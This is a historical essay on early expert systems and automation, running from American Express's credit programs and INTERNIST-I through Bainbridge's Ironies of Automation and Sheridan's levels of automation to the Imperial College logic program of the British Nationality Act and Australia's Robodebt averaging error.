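*The Credit Assistant* (Dzierzanowski, Hestenes and Lawson, 1992) explains that the American Express program settled some referred charges by itself and sent the others to an authoriser with its advice. *AI at AmEx*, in Dr. Dobb's, credits the program with the work of 700 authorisers and reports estimated savings in the tens of millions of dollars, but does not say what happened to the authorisers.

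American Express's next program, the Credit Assistant, reviewed the accounts of customers who had fallen behind or who seemed risky for other reasons. Its recommendations ranged from looking at the account again in a few weeks to cancelling the card. Dzierzanowski and colleagues list among its strengths a control panel with which managers could let the program close certain cases on its own when the workload was unexpectedly heavy. Whether the program replaced or supported the analyst could therefore depend on the number of cases waiting, even if the judgements involved had not changed.

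### From INTERNIST-I to tools for doctors

In the 1970s Jack Myers, a prominent physician at the University of Pittsburgh, and Harry Pople, a computer scientist, began encoding Myers's diagnostic expertise across all of internal medicine. Their program, INTERNIST-I, eventually covered more than 500 diseases.

Its file on each disease listed the findings that went with it. Each finding had two numbers, one for how strongly it suggested the disease and one for how often patients with the disease had it. A disease gained points for findings it explained and lost points for expected findings that were absent and for important findings it left unexplained. The program compared the leading disease with the other candidates, prompted the doctor for more information, and eventually gave a diagnosis.

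Miller, Pople and Myers tested INTERNIST-I on 19 difficult published cases with 43 confirmed diagnoses (*INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, 1982). The program made 25 of the diagnoses, compared with 28 for the hospital's doctors and 35 for the experts who discussed the cases for the journal. This was a respectable result for a program that covered so much of medicine, but its developers soon gave up its basic design.

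Randolph Miller and Fred Masarie used the name "Greek Oracle" model for a design in which the doctor supplies the facts, waits passively while the program works, and receives an answer. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems* (1990), they argued that this design had helped to keep diagnostic programs out of general use. Doctors who have examined a patient know much more than they can type in, and a program can't identify which of the missing facts matter. Doctors also often want help with just one step, such as remembering the less common causes of a symptom, but an INTERNIST-I consultation dealt with the whole diagnosis and could take over half an hour.

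The developers reused its knowledge in Quick Medical Reference (QMR), which ran on a personal computer. A doctor could look up a disease, ask what might cause two findings together, or find out which test would distinguish between two possible diagnoses. *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* describes the redesign as a move to a more interactive, user-controlled approach.

In 1994, Eta Berner and colleagues tested QMR and three other diagnostic programs on 105 difficult cases. Depending on the program, the correct diagnosis appeared among the suggestions in 52 to 71 per cent of the cases it could assess. That would be too unreliable for doctors to accept the suggestions unchecked, especially since most were not relevant. But each program proposed, on average, about two diagnoses per case that experts considered relevant and had not thought of themselves. A doctor who can discard bad suggestions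 may find such a program useful, though the study did not measure whether patients did any better.

Unlike Weizenbaum's, Miller and Masarie's reasons for leaving the doctor in charge concerned time and missing information, so they would weaken if a program could read the patient's whole record and examine the patient. Giving doctors control left room for values, since a doctor could decide with the patient that a risky test wasn't worth having, but it did not ensure that the doctor asked what the patient wanted.

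Medicine had also accepted narrower programs. Miller (1994), in *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, agreed that no single diagnostic system was in widespread use but called this misleading, because many kinds of diagnostic system had become common. Some machines, for example, print an interpretation on an electrocardiogram. The doctor does not have to type anything and can check the interpretation against the tracing.

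### What happened to the early systems

Vendors and enthusiasts had promised much more than help with a few narrow tasks. Feigenbaum, who had formulated the knowledge principle, co-wrote a 1988 book about how companies were using computers, in the words of its subtitle, "to Make Huge Profits". A Los Angeles Times review, *The Rise of the Expert Company* (1988), said the book left little doubt that AI was dramatically changing how some major corporations worked. Forecasters predicted a $4 billion market, but the actual market was an order of magnitude smaller, according to *Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995).

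Users had more modest aims. In *Expert Systems*, a paper on possible uses in space, Buchanan reports that 86 users of tools for building expert systems saw the benefits as copying and preserving expertise, raising productivity, freeing experts for harder problems, and giving inexperienced staff something to consult. He judged that companies were using the programs more as "intelligent assistants" than as replacements. In Britain, d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found that the projects in operation were relatively simple, and that most businesses used cheap software on personal computers.

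Gill took a catalogue of commercial expert systems compiled in 1987 and traced an important subset of them by telephone. About a third were still thriving in 1992, and most of the others had fallen into disuse or been abandoned. The share for expert systems in general was probably somewhat lower, since a prototype that nobody ever used was unlikely to be listed in a catalogue. It is also hard to know how bad this result was without a similar survey of ordinary business software from 1987, much of which companies must also have dropped by 1992.

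Surveys of published reports are more positive. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 systems in use, many of which had cut the time for a task from days to hours or less. But companies are more likely to publish successes than failures, and a report written soon after a system was introduced can't show whether people kept using it. Gill's follow-up is therefore better evidence of how long systems lasted.

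Gill found that systems were abandoned mainly because users did not accept them, their developers left, companies mishandled the move from development to maintenance, or priorities changed. Most of the abandoned systems had not fallen short of their technical or economic goals. Bobrow and colleagues describe such a change of priorities at Xerox, where engineers spent three months on a prototype for diagnosing a disk unit that was taking up 30 to 50 per cent of a repair group's resources. They then had to stop for three months. In that time Xerox replaced the unit with one whose single circuit board a technician could simply swap, so the company no longer needed the diagnostic expertise from either a person or a program.

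The other reasons may be partly technical as well as managerial. If a program stops being useful when its developer resigns, the company should have trained a successor, but the program was also hard for anyone else to change, as Clancey had found with MYCIN's rules. XCON survived at Digital partly because the company could afford to keep people working on its rules. A smaller firm with an equally accurate program might have had to let it go out of date.

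The collapse of the vendors had other causes. Many early systems ran on expensive workstations built for Lisp, the main programming language of AI. By the late 1980s ordinary workstations and personal computers could run expert systems at much lower cost. Symbolics, the best-known maker of Lisp machines, filed for bankruptcy in 1993. IntelliCorp, a leading software vendor, moved from expert systems into object-oriented programming, according to Software Memories' *AI memories*. Around 1990 the trade newsletter Expert Systems Strategies distinguished between vendors and users, and reported that users had grown steadily more confident over the previous three years.

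Vendors could lose sales while a program stayed in use, as at American Express, which first ran the Authorizer's Assistant on Symbolics machines and later moved it to IBM computers. In *American Express Authorizer's Assistant* (Hernandez, 2001), the director in charge of the system said that it had been running since 1988 with its original rules still in production. Its core had grown to over 3,000 rules. The vendor said that only five people maintained it, and that other clients kept quiet about their expert systems because they didn't want competitors to copy them.

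Secrecy can't account for all of the decline. The vendor had an interest in saying that demand was merely hidden, and *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, a survey of British organisations published in 1997, found that they made very little use of expert systems, often only for routine work.

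## What studies of operators and experts found, 1974–2001

Surveys of companies counted the expert systems that people had stopped using, but did not identify what workers knew that was missing from the programs. To find out, psychologists asked operators to think aloud and tracked where pilots looked, and an anthropologist spent years in the laboratories where programmers interviewed experts.

### What the designer leaves to the operator

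Bainbridge (1974), in *Analysis of verbal protocols from a process control task*, studied how people shared out electricity among five steel-making furnaces. The electricity board limited the steelworks to 50 MW over each half-hour and charged heavily for any excess, but steel output was highest when the works used its full allowance. Each furnace had a cycle of about five hours, with stages that needed very different amounts of power. Bainbridge had experienced controllers and university students run a computer simulation of the furnaces while thinking aloud.

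The two groups' control actions looked much alike, but their reasoning differed. Beginners cut the power whenever usage was too high, while experienced controllers first checked whether a furnace was about to finish a stage. Suppose the furnaces draw 60 MW for the first 15 minutes, and one that uses 20 MW is then due to stop. Usage will fall to 40 MW for the rest of the half-hour and average 50 MW, so cutting the power would slow production unnecessarily. A controller needs an up-to-date mental picture of all five furnaces to see this.

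Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that operators of automated plants lose this picture, yet designers rely on them to have it in an emergency. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates every task that he can specify.
2. Operators keep whatever he couldn't work out how to automate, which is an arbitrary collection of tasks. They also have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.
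3. Skill and knowledge fade without use, so operators who mostly watch get worse at running the plant.
4. They have to take over when something has gone wrong, which is when the plant is hardest to run.
5. So the better the automation works, the less prepared operators are for the few occasions when the plant depends on them.

An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few adjustments, while a beginner makes the output swing above and below the target. Bainbridge thought that an experienced operator who had spent a long time only monitoring might control the plant like a beginner. He would then struggle to tell whether a swing came from a fault in the plant or from his own clumsy control. He would also have no time to build up a picture of the process. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up that picture.

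The studies she cites on manual control compare beginners with experienced operators rather than following the same people as their skill fades. The third step was therefore partly an inference, though recent evidence of lost skill among doctors who use AI gives it some support.

Her evidence on monitoring was stronger. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people start missing things after about half an hour of watching a display on which little happens. Designers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because they can write down numbers without taking them in. An automatic controller can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large.

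A computer may also weigh more factors than a person can, and do so faster, so the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether they seem "acceptable". Bainbridge argued that this is an impossible task if the firm bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough. Her argument is convincing for checking the calculation, but less so for checking the goal. An operator who can't tell whether a setting is the most efficient may still notice that it sends more smoke over the town, and object.

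Bainbridge suggested automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and costs little, a short period of manual control in each shift, and practice on simulators, rather than a return to manual control. If a process could fail within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response whatever it cost. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she said the plant should not be built. Engineers can estimate how often a plant would fail, but deciding whether the consequences are acceptable is a value-laden choice, made well before any operator starts work.

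Strauch counted 1,800 scholarly works that had cited Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* by late 2016. In a 2017 tribute that borrows her title, he argued that the problems she described were still unresolved. He places her paper in the aftermath of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, when managers, designers and regulators called for removing operators from such systems to eliminate human error.

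Automation can nevertheless improve safety and output overall. Fatal accidents per flight fell steeply between the 1960s and the end of the century, while airliners became much more automated. Better engines, radar and training also contributed, but given this record, it is hard to believe that lost skill outweighed the gains from automation. Accidents in which out-of-practice pilots fail to cope are also easier to count than accidents that an autopilot prevented.

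The experiments that Bainbridge reviewed had mixed results too. In one, a computer aid made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. In another, people did better by hand when they controlled a single variable, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Her argument is best read as a warning about a division of labour in which a person has nothing to do for months and then has to take over completely.

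### Ten levels of automation

Designers had more options than that. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, considered how people and computers could share control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. They proposed a scale of ten levels, which in simplified form is:

| Level | What the computer does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
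| 1 | Carries out what the person has decided | Does everything up to that point |
| 2 | Lists the options | Chooses |
| 3 | Lists the options and suggests one | Chooses, and may ignore the suggestion |
| 4 | Selects an action | Decides whether to do it |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Selects an action and announces it in time for the person to stop it | Can stop it |
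| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports afterwards | Reads the report |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only if asked | Can ask |
| 9 | Does the whole job and decides whether to report | Learns what the computer chooses to report |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job, and whether to report | Has no part in it |

MYCIN worked at about level 3. The Dutch system in which officials pressed a button to accept student grants was formally at level 5 but in practice closer to level 7.

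A designer can also automate different parts of a task to different degrees. In *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, Brooks and Sheridan describe a mechanical arm system called SUPERMAN, in which a person handled the unpredictable parts of a task and a computer handled the well-defined ones. To remove a nut from a bolt, for example, the operator guided the arm to the nut and pressed a button. The computer then gripped the nut, gave it half a turn and pulled, repeating this until the nut came free, and put it in a box. The operator could take over at any moment by moving the controls.

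In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens developed this idea by separating four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. They suggested that designers could heavily automate the first two but leave more of the choice to a person when mistakes would be serious. This helps with Bainbridge's problem, because an operator who regularly makes choices keeps some practice.

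A system's level on the scale shows little about who makes the value-laden choices. A refrigerator's thermostat works at level 10 because it switches the cooling on and off without informing anyone, but the owner has chosen the temperature. A program that gives a minister three possible sites for an airport works at level 2, but if it leaves out the option of not building one, it settles a more important question than when a refrigerator should run.

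### Machines designed around skilled workers

Mike Cooley, an Irish engineer and trade unionist who worked in Britain, objected to giving a computer the routine part of design and a person the creative part. In *Human Centred Systems*, Cooley (1987) argued that this repeats what Frederick Taylor's "scientific management" did to manual workers when it moved the thinking to the office. He wrote that designers go back and forth between calculation and judgement, and that nobody can say in advance when a calculation will need a judgement. If he is right, separating procedures from choices on paper doesn't guarantee that two parties can do them separately.

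His example was HARNESS, a program that let architects arrange a fixed set of building elements along a corridor on a screen but not design new ones. Architects who had used such systems for two or three years reportedly found it hard to get ordinary design work, because employers assumed they had lost their skill.

Cooley also cites experiments in which an engineer's efficiency at a screen fell by 30 to 40 per cent in the first hour and 70 to 80 per cent in the second. Those figures come from a 1973 conference and can hardly apply to computer-aided design in general, since engineers later used it all day.

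Howard Rosenbrock, a control engineer in Manchester, saw two ways to use computers in design. One was to break the designer's knowledge into a sequence of simple choices that somebody with less training could make, and the other was to give skilled designers better tools. He built a system of the second kind for designers of automatic controls. It drew graphs from which they could judge how stable a control system would be, how quickly it would respond, and how badly a disturbance would upset it. If the design was not good enough, they could use the shape of the graphs to look for improvements. Designers still decided how much speed to give up for stability, using the computer's calculations.

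For machine shops, Cooley favoured a method that David Gossard worked out in a 1975 MIT thesis. A skilled turner moves a joystick or turns a crank to "cut" a part on a screen, and the computer turns the movements into instructions for the lathe. This resembles record-playback, the earlier method in which a machine recorded a machinist's movements, but nobody has to cut a real part first. Cooley reports that large companies and funding bodies were unenthusiastic, and attributes this entirely to politics. He gives no cost comparison, so his explanation is hard to accept as it stands. A turner with a joystick would also still have had trouble with the curved aircraft parts that had favoured numerical control.

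The largest attempt to build a human-centred factory system was a European project with nine partners in Britain, Denmark and West Germany. Cooley puts the European Community's support at £3.8 million over three years. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, the partners demonstrated a group of lathes at Rolls-Royce's Leavesden plant, scheduling software at the University of Bremen, and a small production unit for electrical connectors near Portsmouth. They also built a program that let people sketch a part by hand, discuss it, and send it to a design system. CORDIS reports that this proved the approach flexible and robust, but gives no figures comparing its output, cost or quality with those of a conventional system. It also reports that companies installing such a system for the first time needed significant changes in their organisation, culture, training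 and finance.

Six of the participants expected to sell products and services based on the project in 1990. The idea also reached other factories. Dawson's *From machine-centred to human-centred manufacture* describes a metal fabrication plant in South Australia where employees took on more responsibility and thought well of the change. Machine-tool makers, for ordinary commercial reasons, sold many lathes that an operator could program at the machine, and this gave shops part of what Cooley wanted. But the full approach seems to have remained unusual. EFFRA, an association for European manufacturing research, was still urging industry to adopt it in *Human-Centric Manufacturing* (2026).

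Cooley and Rosenbrock defended human-centred design with two claims. The first was that skilled people with good tools produce better work than a more automated system, which a trial could test. The second was that people ought to have skilled and interesting jobs, even if the factory makes slightly less money. This is a value judgement, and a factory owner could accept every technical result and still reject it. Cooley was open about holding such values. He wrote that technology embodies the assumptions of the society that produces it, and he wanted the European project to respect the dignity of the individual.

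### Rules that experts state but do not follow

By the late 1970s Feigenbaum was calling acquiring knowledge from experts the bottleneck in building expert systems. Bainbridge had met a similar difficulty with the furnace controllers she studied. They talked freely about which furnace would change next, but usually gave only the answer when they chose how large an adjustment to make. Other researchers had found the same with other slow processes. Bainbridge suggested that when people make a decision often, it becomes a habit they can no longer report.

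Shadbolt (1989), in *Expert systems – a natural history*, points out that experts in some fields are well aware of their overall strategy for solving a problem, while those in other fields have no real notion that they are following one.

An expert can also state a rule confidently and not follow it. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, described US Air Force instructors who taught student pilots to look at the cockpit instruments in a fixed order. The instructors believed they used this order themselves. Psychologists tracked the instructors' eyes in a simulator and found that they did not follow it, or any other rule the psychologists could identify. A programmer who had interviewed the instructors would have written down the wrong rule and had no reason to doubt it.

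In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, who taught operations research at Berkeley, used such cases to support a theory of how people acquire skill. They described five stages, which learning to drive illustrates:

- A novice follows rules that need no experience, such as changing gear at a certain speed.
- An advanced beginner also uses cues that are hard to define, such as the sound of the engine.
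- A competent driver chooses a goal, plans how to reach it, and feels responsible for the result.
- A proficient driver sees at once that she is approaching a wet bend too fast, but still has to think about whether to brake.
- An expert slows down by the right amount without thinking about it.

On this view, an expert asked for rules goes back to the beginner's stage and recites what he was once taught. The Dreyfus brothers concluded that a program built from such rules would reach competence at best. In one of their experiments, the chess master Julio Kaplan had to add numbers read out at about one a second while playing at five seconds a move. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This suggests that good players don't need deliberate reasoning to find good moves, although the experiment tested only one player. It also doesn't rule out that a player's brain might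 apply rules he is unaware of.

Some programs nevertheless matched experts. Outside specialists had accepted MYCIN's prescriptions at least as often as those of Stanford's faculty, and Digital used XCON in place of its human experts. The Dreyfus brothers answered that configuring computers involves too many combinations for anyone to develop an intuitive feel for it, so XCON was not competing with intuition. That answer does not apply to chess, because strong players do develop such a feel for the game. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, by examining around 200 million positions a second.

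Deep Blue did not think as Kasparov did, so the Dreyfus brothers could still be right about how experts think. But they were wrong to infer a limit on what a program can achieve from the way people achieve it. A 1980 study of soybean diseases had already given a reason to doubt that inference. Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky compared rules that a plant pathologist had stated with rules that a program had derived from 290 diagnosed cases. On 340 new cases, the expert's rules ranked the right disease first 72 per cent of the time and the program's rules 98 per cent, so the diagnosed cases contained knowledge that the expert had left out of his rules.

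### What knowledge engineers counted as knowledge

The American anthropologist Diana Forsythe studied the people who questioned experts in order to build expert systems. From 1986 she spent several years as a participant observer in their laboratories, most of them at universities, attending meetings and watching how members built programs. Her findings appear in *Studying Those Who Study Us*, a collection of essays published posthumously in 2001.

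The knowledge engineers talked about "extracting" knowledge, as though it were a substance stored in the expert's head. They usually interviewed one expert and took that person to represent the field. They treated knowledge as what the expert could consciously state and what the engineers could write as general rules. They seldom watched the expert at work, so they tended to miss what the expert did without noticing, what the expert learned from colleagues, and what everyone in the workplace took for granted.

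Forsythe found the same habit in how they described their own jobs. When she asked what their work consisted of, they mentioned solving problems and writing programs but left out much of what she saw them do, such as going to meetings, answering messages, teaching and keeping the computers running. She argued that people who overlook this kind of work in their own laboratory will probably overlook it in a hospital too.

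Forsythe thought this helped to explain why expert systems failed so abruptly outside their narrow subject, a failure builders called falling off the "knowledge cliff". MYCIN, for example, accepted a man as the source of amniotic fluid. She blamed the cliff partly on builders' unexamined assumptions about what counted as knowledge, while the builders saw it as a technical problem to be solved with more rules or better reasoning.

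Her observations make this plausible, but nobody had built two versions of a system, one from interviews and one from watching people work, and compared how they failed. The format of the program may also have forced some of the omissions. Roy, in *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, a student paper from MIT, calls her focus on the engineers too narrow because any way of representing knowledge in a program commits the builder to assumptions about what exists and how to reason about it. An engineer who knew that a nurse's tone of voice mattered might have had no way to express it in an if-then rule.

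### Machine-like action and repair

The British sociologist Harry Collins asked why machines do as well as they do, given how much knowledge people can't write down. One of the two explanations he gave in *Artificial Experts* (1990) is that people already do some things in a machine-like way, trying to behave identically each time, whatever the situation. A machine can take over such an action by copying the behaviour. Examples include painting a row of identical chairs and holding a furnace at its set point.

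The other is that people repair what the machine gets wrong, often without noticing. Suppose someone who is 5 feet 9 inches tall uses a calculator to convert this to centimetres:

69 × 2.54 = 175.26

A calculator correctly converts 5 feet 9 inches to 175.26 cm, but nobody would give their height that precisely, because it changes by more than 0.26 cm during the day. The user writes down 175 and credits the calculator with the conversion. MYCIN's users did much the same when they used their own judgement to decide which of a patient's symptoms fitted the program's questions.

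Collins had good evidence that tacit knowledge matters and is easy to overlook. In a 2001 paper, he described how Western laboratories failed for about 20 years to repeat Russian measurements of how long a sapphire crystal vibrates after someone strikes it. A group in Glasgow succeeded only after working alongside a scientist from Moscow. The crystal hung from a fine thread that needed a trace of grease, which the scientist sometimes supplied by drawing the thread across the bridge of his nose. Collins could describe this technique in print, so some tacit knowledge can be put into words. Some of it stays unspoken because nobody realises that it matters.

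Collins expected machines to do badly at actions that depend on understanding a social situation, such as greeting a friend appropriately, unless they could take part in society as people do. Programs trained on very large amounts of human writing have since handled far more of these actions than his argument implied they would. His point about repair has held up better, because it concerns how people use a machine as well as what the machine can do.

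Whether an action is machine-like can depend on a value-laden choice. A computer could take over speeding fines in the Netherlands partly because the government had decided to stop taking differences between drivers into account.

### Skilled judgement and judgements of value

Most of these studies are about tacit skill, and they give much less support to the view that machines can't or shouldn't make value-laden choices. Bainbridge's controllers knew far more than they could say, but she describes them as working within fairly well-defined aims and priorities. The steelworks had already decided to avoid the penalty, make as much steel as possible and protect its quality. A computer that learned the controllers' skill would also take on those aims. The instructors who looked at their instruments in no fixed order were not making a value-laden choice either.

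The Dreyfus brothers thought the two kinds of judgement were more alike than this. In a 1991 paper they applied their stages to ethics, arguing that a beginner follows a rule such as "never lie", while an ethical expert responds well to each situation without consulting a rule. People do seem to get better at breaking bad news or settling a quarrel in roughly this way. But a driver who takes a bend too fast soon finds out, and a chess player knows when he has lost. When two experienced doctors disagree about whether to keep a dying patient on a ventilator, later events may not show which was the expert. A feeling of certainty that comes from long practice is therefore good evidence in driving or chess, but much weaker evidence in a decision like the doctors'.

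One reason Bainbridge gave for keeping people involved was that the public would not accept high-risk systems with no human role. This reason doesn't depend on the operator's skill, so neither better automation nor evidence that the operator was out of practice would necessarily change it.

Forsythe's work on a program for people with migraine shows more directly how values enter a system. She joined the project in the early 1990s with Bruce Buchanan, one of MYCIN's founders. The program was meant to empower patients by explaining migraine and its treatment, and this time the team did observe consultations and interview patients. But Forsythe concluded that the finished prototype reflected the doctors' point of view. It assumed the diagnosis was correct and mostly told patients what neurologists thought they should know, while patients also wanted to know how to live with the pain and what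 it might mean for them. Better interviews could have uncovered more of the patients' questions, but someone would still have had to decide whether to put the patients' questions or the doctors' first.

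## Rules and discretion in law and public administration, 1986–2026

Knowledge engineers struggled because experts could not fully explain what they knew. A statute seems to avoid this difficulty because its rules are already written down. In 1983 a group at Imperial College London tested how well a computer could apply an Act of Parliament using little more than its text.

### The British Nationality Act as a program

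The British Nationality Act 1981 defines who is a British citizen. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes how Sadri, then a student, turned about 50 of the Act's 73 pages into rules in two months without a lawyer's help. The group chose the Act partly because it was too new for courts to have interpreted it. Most of what Sadri left out dealt with offences, amendments to other laws, and decisions at the minister's discretion.

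The result was about 500 rules in a form of logic that the programming language Prolog can run. Each rule has one conclusion and a list of conditions. Section 1(1), for example, gives citizenship to some people born in the United Kingdom after the Act came into force. In plain words, the program's rule for it reads:

A person acquires British citizenship on a certain date under section 1(1) IF

- the person was born in the United Kingdom,
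- the birth was on that date,
- that date is 1 January 1983 or later, and
- the person had a qualifying parent on that date.

Under two further rules, a parent qualifies by being a British citizen or by being settled in the country, and other rules define "settled". The program keeps replacing defined terms with their definitions until it reaches terms that the Act doesn't define, and then prompts the user about them.

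In the group's sample consultation, the user asks whether Peter was a citizen on 16 January 1984. The program works backward from the question, and the user can ask it "why" and "how", as with MYCIN. The user enters that Peter was born in the country on 3 May 1983 and that his father, William, had the right of abode before the Act took effect. The program checks that Peter has not died or lost his citizenship, then answers yes.

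Some of the most basic terms in these definitions are vague, such as "good character" or "reasonable excuse". The program assumed that such conditions were met and included them in its answer. For example, its answer might be that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character, and someone else then had to judge whether he was.

The group treated ministerial discretion in much the same way. Under section 3(4), the Home Secretary may in special circumstances extend the time limit for registering a child from twelve months to six years. The program has one rule for the twelve-month limit and another for the six-year limit, which applies only if the Home Secretary has decided to allow the extension. The program can therefore work out the consequences of that decision without making it.

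### What to assume about an abandoned baby

Missing facts caused more trouble than vague words. Section 1(2) says that a newborn baby found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as having been born there to a qualifying parent, "unless the contrary is shown". Prolog normally treats a statement as false if it can't prove it. This works well for a list of exceptions, because someone whom no exception covers is not an exception. For a baby whose parents nobody knows, it goes wrong:

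1. The program tries to prove that the baby has a qualifying parent. It fails, because it doesn't know who the parents are.
2. It concludes that the baby has no qualifying parent.
3. It takes this as showing the contrary, and refuses citizenship.

Sergot and colleagues point out that this is the opposite of the Act's intended effect. They changed the rule so that the contrary counts as shown only if both parents have been identified and neither qualifies. If either parent is unknown, the rule now favours the baby.

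Parliament had made a value-laden choice here about who should suffer when nobody knows the facts, even though the example involves no vague word or ministerial discretion. It presumably thought leaving a baby without a nationality was worse than occasionally granting citizenship by mistake. A programmer who accepted the programming language's usual treatment of missing facts would have reversed that choice without noticing.

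The program also exposed a gap in the law. If the parents turned up later and neither qualified, the program would have to withdraw its conclusion, but the Act made no provision for this. The group showed the program to Home Office officials who had helped draft the Act, and the officials saw that such a program might help in writing laws as well as applying them.

### Leith's objection

Philip Leith, a computer scientist who had moved to the law school at Queen's University Belfast, attacked the Imperial College approach in "Fundamental Errors in Legal Logic Programming" (1986). The dispute reached the *Guardian* in 1987, and Robert Kowalski, who led the Imperial group, replied there. In *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, Leith (2010) again argues against treating law as a stable core of rules that a program can apply. He describes law as a contest in which each side builds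 an interpretation against the other's.

Leith's evidence comes partly from interviews with barristers that he and John Morison conducted. The barristers valued knowing how to move a case along more than knowing the relevant law. One said that the success of almost every case depended on the judge. Another described licensing cases, in which breweries pay for argument over every word of a statute. Leith finds it ludicrous to imagine two lawyers waving rival printouts at a judge.

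Some of his technical complaints are weaker. He says the group used counterfactuals, but he defines a counterfactual as an ordinary if-then statement, when it is a claim about what would have happened in other circumstances. The Act does contain some counterfactuals, such as one about a parent who would have become a citizen but for dying. Sergot and colleagues discuss how hard these were to handle. They had to work out what the drafters meant and then write separate rules for people who had died.

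The group had also said that it was trying only to apply rules mechanically to individual cases, not to simulate legal reasoning. In *The Use of Logical Models in Legal Problem Solving* (1990), Kowalski and Sergot argued that a program with one fixed interpretation could help with the routine administration of complicated laws. For advising citizens or testing a proposed law, they wanted programs that could hold several conflicting interpretations.

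That reply concedes much of what Leith says about courts, but it shows a limit to his evidence. People hire barristers for cases worth arguing about, so barristers see few people like Peter, whose citizenship follows from two birth dates and a place. A passport office sees thousands of such people. The difficulty with the reply is that somebody has to choose the fixed interpretation. If an agency chooses it and builds it into a program, people who could have argued for another interpretation may never learn that one existed.

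Leith also claims that legal expert systems were never really used. Kowalski describes logic programming as arguably the dominant way of representing legal documents since the 1980s, but he is referring to research on AI and law. Leith's claim is more accurate for the British projects he knew than for government offices elsewhere. By the mid-1990s Australia's Department of Veterans' Affairs was using a rule-based program from SoftLaw, a Canberra company, to help officials assess compensation claims.

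### Australia and Germany draw the line at discretion

As agencies bought such systems, governments had to say which decisions a program could make. Australia's Administrative Review Council, which advised the government on administrative law, published *Automated Assistance in Administrative Decision Making* in 2004. Its first principle was that expert systems that make decisions "would generally be suitable only for decisions involving non-discretionary elements". Its second was that such systems "should not automate the exercise of discretion". The systems could help an official exercise discretion, as long as they didn't steer the official towards a particular outcome.

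The Council had a legal reason for this that doesn't depend on what machines can do. When Parliament gives an official discretion, the official has to consider each case. An official who always applies a fixed rule acts unlawfully, even if the rule is sensible, and a program that applies a fixed rule has the same fault. According to *Computer says “no”*, by the barrister Hogan-Doran (2017), the government adopted the Council's 27 principles in a 2007 guide for agencies. The guide was based on the assumption that people would handle discretion and judgement, but it contained little about how they would do so.

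Australian statutes did not always restrict automation to decisions without discretion. Section 495A of the Migration Act lets the minister use computer programs for any purpose for which the minister "may, or must" make a decision, and "may" usually signals discretion. The law treats the program's decision as the minister's own. Hogan-Doran reports that a judge asked whether the decision-maker in such arrangements is the programmer, the policy-maker, the authorised official or the computer.

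A tax case shows why the answer matters. In 2014 an official used a template to send a taxpayer named Pintarich a letter that appeared to accept a lump sum and waive the interest he owed. The tax office later said it had not decided to waive the interest. In 2018 two of three Federal Court judges agreed, because no official had gone through the mental process of making that decision. The dissenting judge thought people should be able to rely on what an agency tells them, however it produces its letters.

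Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an agency to issue a fully automated decision only if another legal provision permits it and there is "weder ein Ermessen noch ein Beurteilungsspielraum" (neither discretion nor room for assessment). Discretion is the choice of what to do once the facts and the law are settled, such as whether to order the demolition of an illegal building. Room for assessment is leeway in how to apply certain terms, as when examiners mark an oral exam and a court will not substitute its own mark.

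German courts recognise room for assessment only in limited areas. They fully review most decisions that depend on vague terms, such as whether a trader is "reliable" enough to stay in business, as though each had one right answer. Section 35a therefore does not itself stop a legislature from letting a program decide who is reliable. Its test is whether the official or the court has the final say, not whether the decision depends on values.

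Another German provision, Section 24, requires agencies to investigate the facts themselves. An agency that uses automation must consider relevant information a person has given it that the automated process would not pick up. German tax returns have a field for such information, and if a taxpayer writes an explanation there, the return goes to an official.

### Robodebt

The most damaging failure of an automated government scheme in Australia involved a calculation that appears to fall on the safe side of both lines. From 2015 Centrelink, which runs the country's social security payments, compared the earnings people had reported to it with those their employers had reported to the tax office. By late 2016 it had automated most of the process, which people came to call Robodebt.

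Australian unemployment benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's figures usually covered a whole year. If someone did not supply other evidence, the system spread the annual figure evenly over the employment period the employer had reported, which was often the full year.

Suppose Mia earns $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13. She correctly reports earning nothing while on benefits. The tax office has a total of $13,000, and her employer has entered the whole year as the dates of her job. Averaging gives

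$13,000 / 26 = $500 a fortnight

The system now treats her as having earned $500 in every fortnight she was on benefits. Suppose the benefit is $550 and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. The system calculates that Centrelink overpaid her by (500 − 100) × 0.5 = $200 a fortnight, or $2,600 over 13 fortnights, when in fact she owes nothing.

Two other people, Tom and Ravi, might have the same annual income and the same 13 fortnights on benefits. Tom earned $500 every fortnight of the year and hid it. Ravi earned $1,000 in each fortnight he claimed benefits, hid it, and earned nothing for the rest of the year.

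| | Actual earnings per fortnight on benefits | Actual overpayment | Debt from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | $0 | $0 | $2,600 |
| Tom | $500 | $2,600 | $2,600 |
| Ravi | $1,000 | $5,850 | $2,600 |

The annual total is consistent with all three, so it is a good reason to ask Mia for payslips but not evidence that she owes $2,600.

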